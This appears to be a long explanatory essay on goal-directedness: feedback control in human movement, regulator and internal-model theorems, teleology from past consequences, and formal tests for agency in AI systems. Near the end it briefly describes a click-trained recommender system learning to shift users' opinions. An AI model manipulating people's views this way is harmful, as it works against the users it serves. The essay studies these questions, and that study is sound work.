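Researchers disagree about how much of this happens when a person moves an arm. In many older theories, the brain first works out a desired path for the hand and then follows it. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational models, describes some in which the hand takes the smoothest path and others in which the turning forces at the joints change most smoothly. In *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control*, Todorov observes that this work focused on finding the best path and ignored sensory feedback.

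In 2002, Todorov and Jordan proposed a different theory in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*. They started from the old puzzle of how people reliably achieve their goals with movements that are rarely the same in detail. Their model has a cost, made up of squared errors and squared commands like the trolley's, and a rule that determines what to do from any state of the body. It has no reference trajectory for the hand to follow. Larger commands also produce more random error in the movement, so a needless correction both takes effort and adds error.

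The best rule therefore leaves some deviations alone. Suppose two fingers have to press on a plate with a combined force of 10 newtons, and normally press with 5 each. If they drift to 3 and 7, the total is still 10, so nothing needs correcting. If they drift to 4 and 7, the total is 1 too high. Taking half a newton off each finger corrects this, while returning both to 5 would require changes of 1 and 2. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, state the general principle that people correct deviations from their average movement only when these interfere with the task.

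Walking provides some evidence for this principle. For *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010) recorded people walking on a treadmill at five speeds. To stay in place, a walker has to match the speed of the belt, but many combinations of stride length and stride time achieve this. At 1.2 metres a second, for example, a walker can take a 1.2-metre stride in one second or a 1.32-metre stride in 1.1 seconds. People's strides varied much less in ways that changed their speed than in ways that did not. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares this selectiveness to that of a helmsman, who corrects for gusts more vigorously in a narrow channel than on the open sea. It reports that experiments in which a machine pushes the moving arm also support the principle.

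Other results fit less well. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, studied people holding an object still with three fingers. They analysed how the forces changed over time as well as how much they varied, and found active control even of variables that did not affect the task. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, had people learn to reach through several points in turn. With practice, their hands settled into a stereotyped path, and variation did not always shrink where the task required it. That looks more like following a learned trajectory, at least for highly practised movements.

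The pattern of variation does not prove that the movement uses feedback. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* simulates an arm pointing at a line, where only the hand's distance from the line matters. The hand's position can vary more along the line than across it even if the arm senses nothing during the movement, because tensing opposing muscles in advance makes the arm stiffer across the line.

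### Would controlled perceptions be enough?

Powers and Yin reject the whole approach because, in their view, an organism that controls what it senses need not compute the right commands. Yin imagines a thermostat that predicts the temperature from the season and the colour of the leaves outside, and thinks it would fail even with a very powerful computer. It probably would if it had no thermometer. But the rule in optimal feedback control takes the sensed state of the body as an input, so it is a feedback controller too. The objection works better against the older theories, in which the brain computes a path and the commands to produce it.

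Uncorrected variation is not evidence for one view over the other, because both can explain it. If someone controls the total force of two fingers, the individual forces can vary. Similarly, Powers's own subjects kept two cursors level with each other while both drifted up and down the screen. Someone who thinks people control their perceptions can say that they correct whatever they are controlling and leave the rest alone, which is nearly the same as the minimal intervention principle.

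The trolley has no reference trajectory, but its cost includes the square of its final distance from 0, so 0 serves as a reference signal for the end of the movement. Todorov and Jordan remove the list of positions the hand should pass through, but the task still has to specify where the hand should finish.

In some cases the two descriptions coincide exactly. For example, a simple loop with no deadline and no model might halve the trolley's distance from 0 at every step. This rule also minimises the squared move plus half the squared distance, summed over every step from now on. An observer could describe the trolley as minimising that sum or as controlling its position with a gain of one half, and could not tell from any record of its movements which description was right.

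The two accounts predict different behaviour when the task has a deadline. The trolley's rule corrects a third of a push when two moves remain and half of it when one remains, while a loop with a constant gain corrects the same share both times. Powers could add a higher loop that raises the gain as time runs out, but this would be an extra assumption, whereas the rising fractions follow from the cost. But anyone who uses costs has to explain where the cost comes from, and a researcher who is free to choose one after seeing the data can fit a great many movements.

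### Acting on old readings

The best argument for prediction in movement is that sensory feedback is slow. What a person sees takes roughly a tenth of a second or more to affect her hand movement, and a quick reach may be over in half a second.

Delay can make the trolley overshoot. Suppose a controller tries to halve the trolley's distance from 0 at every step, but its readings are two steps old. After standing at 8 for some time, the trolley moves to 4 and then to 0. The controller's reading is still 8, so the trolley continues to −4 and then to −6, where it stays for one step before turning back. A more cautious controller could move the trolley by only a seventh of the measured distance at each step. The trolley would never overshoot, but after six steps it would still be more than 2 away from 0.

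A controller that keeps a record of its recent moves can do better. It takes the old reading, 8, and subtracts the moves it has made since to estimate where the trolley is now. It then halves that estimate, and the trolley goes to 4, 2 and 1 as if there were no delay. Chrisley makes the general point that a system whose output alters its later input must anticipate its own output to anticipate that input properly. Engineers and physiologists call the part that makes such predictions a forward model. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* describes optimal feedback control as estimating the body's state by combining the forward model's predictions with signals from the senses, allowing for the delay of each.

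The estimate is only as accurate as the model. If someone pushes the trolley, the controller will not detect it for two steps, and if the wheels slip, every estimate will be wrong until the readings reflect the slip.

Delay is a serious problem for the claim that brains never need to predict, but not for the claim that they often do not need to. The disturbances in Powers's experiments were so slow that a delay of a fifth of a second hardly mattered, and a simple feedback loop was enough. His results therefore do not show how people manage a tennis serve. They could do so partly with stiff muscles or low gain and partly with forward models, and the proportions may well differ between movements.

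### Must a good controller be a model?

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title has had far more influence than the proof justifies. If the claim were true in any strong sense, it would settle the argument between Yin and the modellers.

Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy. They called it a model if it behaves like a simplified copy of the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". If two actions would do equally well in some situation, a regulator that chooses between them at random is as good as any other, but the theorem does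 not apply to it.

The theorem's result about the remaining regulators is also quite weak. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the theorem as showing that the regulator's action is fixed by the state of the system. That could be true of a regulator that does the same thing in every state. In a climate where D is always 10, a heater jammed at an output of 10 holds the room at exactly 20, so by this standard it is a model of the room.

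Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. The thermostat with integral control illustrates it. The thermostat removes the error completely in steady weather but leaves a small error while the weather keeps cooling. To remove that error too, the heater's output would have to keep rising with no error to drive it. An engineer can arrange this by adding a second accumulator, which stores a rate of change, so that the controller contains something that changes in step with the weather.

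In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions that one standard version of the principle requires. This version concerns an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" such as the room, and a controller.

1. The environment changes by its own rules and nothing else affects it. The controller observes the whole state of the plant.
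2. Wherever everything starts, the plant and environment eventually reach the target states and stay there.
3. Once they are there, the way the controller changes no longer depends on what it senses.
4. Once they are there, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the settled controller is a model of the whole settled system, including the controller itself. "Model" here means that the system's states can be grouped so that the controller's state changes in step with the group the system is in. Concluding that the controller models the environment alone requires the fourth assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. They also call the third assumption strong. It excludes any controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin, such as an ordinary household thermostat, which keeps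 switching the heater on and off.

### The doorstop's beliefs

Virgo and colleagues remove these restrictions by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent need not see its whole environment. They assume only that the agent and environment change deterministically in discrete steps. An observer first chooses which joint states of the agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include a set that the pair never leaves once inside it.

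For example, a heater might switch on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. The room gains a degree each step with the heater on and loses one with it off. As long as the system starts properly, the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change in response to the sensor as a reasonable person's would if she were allowed to forget details. Both beliefs imply that the room is within the target range.

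According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and imply that its goal is met.

Because the theorem covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so under the theorem it has a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with each clue. They place most systems between the two. They also say that the good set and the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the agent. Conant and Ashby had concluded that engineers should always start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think their own theorem supports that advice.

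So we cannot tell from their result whether the brain contains forward models. Yin could accept the theorem and say that his loops have beliefs only in the sense that the doorstop does. The interesting question is how much an agent's states have to track, which depends on what the agent can do.

### What a flexible agent's choices give away

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind study agents that can pursue many goals. They test a claim associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require another. They conclude that no agent can be flexible in a certain sense without having learned how its environment works.

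They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent sees its state completely. The probabilities of moving from one state to another depend only on the present state and the action, and never change. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals can be chains of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For example, a repair robot may either mend a machine in several steps or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

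Under these assumptions, with n greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at chains of 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.05 if it is perfect at chains of 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on chains of 51, the error is at most about 0.14.

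The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, suppose a robot can try to have a sticky door open either at most three times in ten or more often than that. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we raise the three to four, five and so on, the number at which the robot switches goals shows roughly how often the door opens.

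Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the very next state can be perfect without having learned anything about the probabilities. The trolley example is similar. Suppose the trolley could run on either of two tracks, one where every push carries it twice as far as intended and one where every push carries it half as far. With one move left, the best push on both tracks is two fifths of the remaining distance. With two moves left, it is two ninths on the first track and a third on the second. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the last push which track the rule was made for, but could tell from the one before. The card with the fractions on it contains information about the track, even though the trolley that follows it makes no predictions.

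This theorem is better than Conant and Ashby's because it defines a model as something that predicts what will happen, and a jammed heater has no such model. But its assumptions are demanding. The goals in the proof are close to questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that handles them all well has the answers. An experiment partly addresses this objection. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer chains.

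The theorem shows that the information is in the agent's behaviour but, as Richens and colleagues make clear, not that the agent uses it to plan. The information could be there in the same way that it is on the trolley's card. Other researchers have looked inside language models and found signs of planning. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that do not. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be seen as containing one.

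None of this requires a thermostat to have much of a model, because it has one simple kind of goal and controlling its heater does not involve choosing between long chains of events. A person who can cross a strange city by bus, on foot or by asking the way is closer to the agents in the theorem. Yin's loops would need a lot of information about the city to do as well.

Even a perfect model does not determine which goal an agent pursues. Richens and colleagues treat the goal as a separate input, and the agent can use the same knowledge to pursue whichever goal it receives. For example, a householder can use a frost forecast to keep her pipes from freezing, while a vandal can use it to choose which night to turn off her heating.

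## Past consequences as the source of present goals

A householder and a vandal can use the same frost forecast for opposite ends, so the forecast can't be the source of their goals. An intention or a dial setting contains a goal in the present, but that doesn't explain how the goal got there. One answer is that a system behaves in a certain way because behaviour of that kind had a certain result in the past. This explanation, which grew out of a theory that referred only to the present, needs neither a cause in the future nor an inner picture of the goal.

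### What the situation requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper) held that purposive behaviour occurs because the situation is one in which the goal requires it. Suppose a hungry cat is sitting under a shelf with a fish on it. Before the cat moves, it is true that jumping would get it the fish. This is a fact about the present, even though it concerns what would happen next.

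Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates the idea in terms of an "instrumental property". An animal has such a property when its build and position mean that if it soon does A, it will shortly reach G. It has eating as a goal if it reliably does whatever it physically can that will lead to eating. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so will bring food. The generalisation is useful because killing and climbing may have little else in common.

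The physiologist Denis Noble criticised Taylor's book in 1967. As Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Taylor seemed to need differences in behaviour that had no counterpart in the nervous system. Taylor replied that each piece of behaviour might match a neural event, and yet only the behaviour might show a pattern that explained anything. Thermostats illustrate this. One contains a bending metal strip and another a chip, so a list of their internal events would look like a jumble, but both turn on the heat when the room is too cold. Noble answered that the dispute had then become conceptual rather than empirical. This counts against Taylor, who had wanted evidence to decide between teleological and mechanistic explanations. If both descriptions of a thermostat are true, further measurements will not show which one deserves to be called the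 explanation. (The philosopher D. H. Mellor also accused Taylor of two fallacies in 1968, and L. G. Holborow replied with a paper on Mellor's mistakes.)

Taylor's account also has trouble with the limits of what animals can detect. A cat may jump for a fish behind a pane of glass, although jumping will not get it the fish, or stay where it is when the fish is in a closed tin, although knocking the tin down would open it. According to *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), Bennett's own account has the animal "register" that its situation is of the right kind. That helps, but it puts something about the goal back inside the animal and doesn't explain how the animal came to respond this way.

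### Wright's formula

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright turned Taylor's idea into a formula. As Koons (1998) states it in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, behaviour B occurs for the sake of G exactly when two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The first condition is too weak by itself. Running for a train tends to wear out shoes, but nobody runs for the sake of worn-out shoes. The second condition excludes this case, because wearing out her shoes is no part of why the runner runs.

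The second condition explains an act by what the act leads to, but it can be true without backward causation. Ashby (1952) describes an example in *Design for a Brain*, an experiment in which the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. At first the rat jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. The eleventh press stops a shock only after the rat has pressed, so that effect can't have caused the press. But the earlier presses also stopped shocks, and this changed the rat so that it now goes to the pedal when shocked.

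If the experimenter disconnects the pedal overnight, the rat will still go straight to it in the morning, at least for a while. Pressing no longer stops the shocks, so its present effect cannot be the cause of the rat's behaviour. Millikan would therefore change the second condition to say that B occurs because past instances of B tended to bring about G. Wright rejected the change, and Koons defends him, arguing that pressing's tendency to stop shocks is a timeless fact about how the world works and that such facts can help to explain present events. Perhaps they can, but this fact has influenced the rat only through its earlier presses.

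Past consequences also help explain behaviour directed at goals that do not exist. Boorse proposed in 1976 that behaviour is directed to a goal G if G requires it and it would have changed, within limits, in whatever way G required. But a cat waiting at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, and nothing it could do is required for catching a mouse that isn't there. Boorse replied that waiting is appropriate because it is the kind of behaviour that catches mice when they are there. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, objects that "lurking around empty mouseholes" is a kind of behaviour that never catches any. The objection is partly a joke, but it shows that the present scene does not settle which kind matters. The cat's history can settle it, because the cat has sometimes caught mice by waiting at mouseholes, and that is why it is waiting now.

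### From ancestors to a set point

In natural selection, the history behind the second condition may be millions of years long. Garson's *Function and Teleology* describes the process as cyclical. A trait has an effect, the effect helps the trait's bearers survive or reproduce, and so later individuals have the trait too.

A reference signal can arise in this way. Suppose each animal in a population regulates its body temperature around a reference that it inherits from its parent. The reference is 39 degrees in 99 per cent of the animals and 37 degrees in the rest. Food is scarce, and a cooler body needs less of it, so animals with the lower reference leave 10 per cent more surviving offspring. They become the majority after 49 generations and 99 per cent of the population after 97.

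An animal born then has a reference of 37 because that setting saved its ancestors food. Each step is ordinary causation running forward in time. Nothing in the animal needs to represent food savings or offspring, because the reference can be as simple as a neuron's built-in firing rate. Biologists connected natural selection with purpose long before Wright. Garson quotes the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that in the light of Darwin's theory every reflex must be purposive. That would include the knee-jerk reflex, which Nagel thought had no goal.

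### From rewards to a set point

In *Science and Human Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner compared inherited reflexes, which evolve because they help the species survive, with operants, which are acts that become more frequent because they have important consequences for the individual. He thought that both raise the question of purpose for the same reason, and that one can reject final causes in the same way for both. His *Selection by Consequences* (1981) extends this "causal mode" to the evolution of cultures.

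Ashby gives the example of a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it, but later it settles where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. To see how this could set a reference, suppose the kitten is at first equally likely to lie 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres from the fire. Only 1 metre is comfortable, and each comfortable nap doubles the kitten's tendency to choose that distance relative to each of the others. The chance that it lies down at 1 metre rises from 1/4 to 2/5 after one comfortable nap, 8/11 after three and 32/35 after five. If the kitten can judge distance by sight, 1 metre can then serve as a reference. When someone drags its cushion towards the fire, the kitten moves back before it gets too hot.

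This history needs something that makes one result count as better than another. A comfortable nap strengthens the habit because the kitten's nervous system already responds to skin temperature in a certain way, and the kitten inherited that response. Reinforcement therefore builds new references on older ones, much as one control loop can set the reference of another. (Training an artificial agent has a similar structure, and some formal definitions of agents treat it as a causal path from results to behaviour.)

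Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this is a special kind of causation. Ringen (1993), in *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences*, argues that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. Burgos complains that no defender of Skinner's idea has explained what the causal mode is. The complaint seems fair, since every step in the kitten's history is an ordinary cause and the only unusual feature is that the results of its earlier naps affect where it lies down next.

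### Ashby's ultrastable system

Ashby wanted to explain how a machine could come to behave adaptively without anyone specifying the right connections. He described what he called an ultrastable system. Some of its variables, which he called step-functions, stay constant until a main variable, such as temperature, reaches a critical value, and then jump. Each jump changes how the main variables affect one another. The jumps stop only when the new arrangement keeps the main variables away from their critical values.

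Suppose the heated room has a thermostat with integral control, which takes its gain and its reference from a list that someone has filled in at random. A switch moves to the next entry whenever the room gets colder than 15 degrees or hotter than 25, and moves on again every ten minutes until the room is back within that range. The room starts at 20 degrees.

| Entry | Gain per hour | Reference | Result |
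|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40 | The room passes 25 degrees within two minutes |
| 2 | −1 | 20 | The feedback is positive, and the room drifts up to about 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | The room cools and settles at 22 |

The thermostat now has a reference of 22, although nobody chose it. That value remains because it kept the room within the limits, so it satisfies Wright's second condition after a history of less than half an hour. It need not be the best value. If an entry of 17 with the same gain had come earlier in the list, the thermostat would have kept that instead.

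Ashby built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. Each of its four pivoted magnets sent the others a current that depended on how far it had turned. Rotary switches set the strength and direction of these effects, using values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved to the next position.

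In one run Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit. The magnet swung away, the switch moved once, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three values that failed before a fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The homeostat became unstable and then reached settings that made it stable again. Those settings depended on the fibre, and when he removed it the machine became unstable again.

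Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it will increase every roll until the aircraft is lost. An ultrastable one would make the same mistake only until the roll reached a critical value, and would then start changing its connections. (It would need to find a good one before the aircraft hit the ground.)

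He called this a "natural selection" of behaviour patterns. An unstable arrangement tends to destroy itself and leave room for a stable one, just as the dead cannot breed. He explained Mowrer's rat in the same way. The shock excites the brain, and while the excitation is high, the connections between skin and muscle keep changing until one of them makes the rat press the pedal. Di Paolo (2006) points out that the mechanisms in real organisms have yet to be specified. The theory also takes the critical values as given. In an animal, these values must lie inside the lethal limits so that its behaviour changes before it dies, and they most likely come from natural selection.

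### The leak that protects itself

In Boorse's counterexample to Wright's formula, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas, which knocks out any scientist who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks them out, so by Wright's formula it is there in order to knock them out. Obesity can likewise keep a person sedentary, which keeps the person obese. Koons adds the example of ice that stays in a crevice because it holds the crevice open.

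Many philosophers reply that self-maintenance is not selection. Garson explains that the leak is not there because it knocked out scientists more effectively than some alternative did. The ultrastable thermostat does involve selection, since it tried a reference of 40 and dropped it. But selection among alternatives is not enough for a goal either, since hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones without trying to last.

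Neither the leak nor the pebble adjusts its behaviour. If a scientist arrives in a gas mask, the gas keeps leaking as before and he repairs the leak. Boorse requires that the behaviour would have changed as the goal required, which rules out both cases. Grim objects that a person may take an easy route to a goal but give up rather than take a hard one. This is true, and it shows that the range of adjustment can be narrow. But even on the easy route the person has to watch where she is going, whereas the leak adjusts nothing.

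Koons discusses a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a regime breeds a persecuted minority for a gene that makes seeing painful and nearly impossible. The gene spreads because of this effect, so there is real selection, but it sounds wrong to call impairing vision the gene's function. Koons would add the condition that a proper function must fit in with most of the organism's other functions. A simpler reply for questions about goals is that the breeders have the goal of impairing vision, and their victims' eyes do not steer towards it.

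### A duplicate with no history

Millikan imagines that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of you. On her theory, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching of an itch has no function either, because the double lacks a suitable history. She accepts this result because she is defining what purpose is in the actual world, as a chemist defines what water is, and nothing so complex has ever arisen there without such a history. The double's parts and behaviour only appear to have purposes, much as fool's gold only appears to be gold.

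The double is less convincing as an argument about goals. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to leave a working thermostat, that thermostat could be wired to a heater and would control a room's temperature just as an ordinary one does, for the same reasons. Similarly, the double may have relieved a dozen itches by evening. Its next scratch could then have a history of success that its first one lacked, but its hand would reach the itch in the same way.

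Millikan's theory accounts for malfunction better than the present feedback loop does. A can opener that cannot open a can is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart is still supposed to pump. Their functions cannot come from their present abilities, because neither can now do what it is for. A thermostat from a shop no longer does what its makers built it to do if a spring snaps, whereas the scrapyard thermostat merely stops behaving as it did. History therefore supplies a standard for malfunction, while the present loop explains the steering.

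### Trying something for the first time

The first person who set out to build a telephone was not repeating an act that had produced one before. Koons makes a similar objection to Millikan, arguing that on her account even a widget that works exactly as its designer planned has no function until its success leads to copies.

She can give a better answer with "derived" functions, which a new thing gets from whatever produced it. The human capacity to form intentions has a long history of producing acts that carried out those intentions. The inventor's intention comes from that capacity, so its function is to bring about what it represents, in this case a telephone. Garson reports another reply, that designers perform a kind of "virtual" selection when they try out variants in imagination and keep the most suitable.

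Both replies are reasonable, but they reintroduce the inner picture. The same capacity with the same history could have produced an intention to build a mousetrap, so to explain why the inventor is working towards a telephone, we have to say what the intention is about. Past consequences can replace such a picture in explaining a reflex or a habit, but not in explaining a deliberate first attempt.

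### When the results stop

The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has only the remains of eyes. Eyes spread among its ancestors because they enabled sight, and Koons objects that on Millikan's account the remains must still have the function of seeing. Many defenders of historical theories therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions. Garson describes Paul Griffiths's proposal to consider a period long enough for the trait to have started to shrink if it had been useless.

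A goal can also persist after the results that established it have stopped. In summer, when nobody lights the fire, the kitten may still lie down a metre from the cold hearth, and go back there if someone moves its cushion. The habit grew because of the warmth, but the kitten is now steering towards a place. Moving the cushion shows what the kitten is controlling now, but finding out why the habit grew would require knowing about the winter's naps.

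A system's present goal differs from the past consequence that selected it, even while the system is working well. The ultrastable thermostat kept its reference of 22 because the room then stayed between 15 and 25. If an open door cools the room to 18, the heater works to bring it back to 22, although 18 is also within those limits and the selection did not favour 22 over it. Similarly, body temperatures of 37 degrees spread because animals that had them left more offspring, but the animals regulate their temperature, not the number of their offspring, so even a neutered cat looks for a warm place to sleep.

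We cannot infer a system's present goal directly from what selection favoured. The same limits could have left another house with a reference of 17, and a householder could have set a reference of 22 in a moment by turning a dial.

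## Goal-directedness in artificial agents

A thermostat's goal is the temperature set on its dial. A trained neural network's goal is harder to identify, because training adjusts millions of connection strengths and nobody writes a goal into any of them. Several researchers have therefore tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to test a system for it, partly because a capable system with the wrong goal could do serious harm. Their definitions all refer to an outcome that may lie in the future, so each must avoid making that outcome a cause of present behaviour.

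### The intentional stance

Much of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts it from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Dennett also described a design stance, which the formal work mostly leaves out. In his view, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

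One account places the goal in an observer's hypothesis, which exists in the present. An observer can predict a missile's turns by supposing that its goal is to hit a ship, even if it never hits one. But the hypothesis does not explain what in the missile produces those turns.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws easily predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, which "it wants to reach the ground" would not explain. By contrast, a mechanical description of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

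Researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave as if they were. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying such simple systems even if they lack something important, as sceptics claim.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer has a record of what went into a system and what came out. She can explain it as the work of a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or of an agent, which does whatever best achieves some goal, apart from occasional slips. If she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

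P(agent | record) = A / (A + B)

A is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the goals she considers, and B is their probability averaged over all the rules.

Suppose an on-off thermostat senses only "cold" or "warm". It could follow one of four rules: heat always, never, only when cold, or only when warm. The observer considers four goals: a hot room, a cold room, a room near the setting, and a room far from it. A different rule best serves each goal. If she weights the rules equally and the goals equally, A always equals B, and the probability stays at one half however long she watches.

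A more complicated system can be more likely to count as an agent. Suppose a system with blinds, fans and a heater has to choose between two actions in each of ten situations. It could follow any of 1,024 rules, but the observer still considers only four goals. If the system always takes the action that best serves the goal "near the setting", and no other goal would produce the same ten actions, then A is 1/4 and B is 1/1,024. The probability that the system is an agent is then about 0.996.

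The goal lets an observer predict behaviour so well partly because the observer knows how houses work. Someone who knows that the system keeps a room near its temperature setting can predict that it will lower the blinds only if they also know that sunshine warms the room. Orseau and colleagues noted that if a theory assumes that working out an agent's best actions requires no computation, everything may start to look like an agent. In one version of their theory, they compensate by penalising the length of a goal's description twice as heavily.

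They tested the method on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations based each move on the last move and the contents of the square ahead, which allows about 100 trillion rules. The agent explanations had only four goals, one for each balloon. The method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent. An agent could switch goals, provided it did so rarely.

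### Where the room ends up

In his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". It must do so from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin, and despite disturbances along the way. This definition does not require an observer's hypothesis. The target configurations describe where the process leads and do not have to act on it.

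The room with a thermostat qualifies. With the dial at 20 and the gain at 9, it can start anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees and still end up between 18 and 19.5, if the weather would leave the unheated room at anything from 0 to 15. With a timer that always adds ten degrees, it ends up between 10 and 25. The timer's target set is ten times as wide as the thermostat's and as wide as the unheated room's.

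But in steady weather the room with the timer also returns to one temperature after someone opens a door, and so does the unheated room. The ball in a bowl that troubled Nagel likewise returns to the bottom after a push. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimization. They meet the definition, but people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive.

Flint treats the thermostat and the room as one system, without separating what optimizes from what is optimized, because he wants to describe the tendency of the whole. His approach is less useful for identifying which part of the system has the goal.

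### If the heater cooled the room

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Flint and another to Orseau's method, which considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Everything the rock does fits the description "it is trying to stop the water", but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

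Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and heading left only 30 per cent. The events of one trial form a simple chain:

decision → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each event, which determines how that event depends on the ones before it. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse get used to the change. If she puts the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse learns to head left. It also learns to head left if she makes the ice so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. The mechanisms therefore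 have arrows of their own:

slipperiness of the ice → policy ← usual place of the cheese

These arrows run from later events in the trial to an earlier one, which Kenton and colleagues note fits well with the idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. Each arrow summarises a path through earlier trials, whose results changed the policy that the mouse now follows. The mouse learned on Monday where the cheese usually is, and the usual place is the same on Tuesday. The cheese it eats on Tuesday has no effect on the decision that led to it. Wright's formula, that behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about its goal, can here be tested by experiment.

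A further experiment distinguishes the goal from the means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only for that purpose.

We can test whether a thermostat is an agent by changing the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will not adapt. It will keep the heater on as the room gets colder, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Including the design process therefore adds a causal arrow from outcome to policy, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and this process together form an agent.

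They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The training process adapts to what actions lead to, but the finished policy generally does not. Their example is a system that recommends content and earns reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If that model is built from past users' clicks, it reflects how recommendations changed those users' opinions. The system can then learn to shift people's opinions, although no future opinion has any effect on it.

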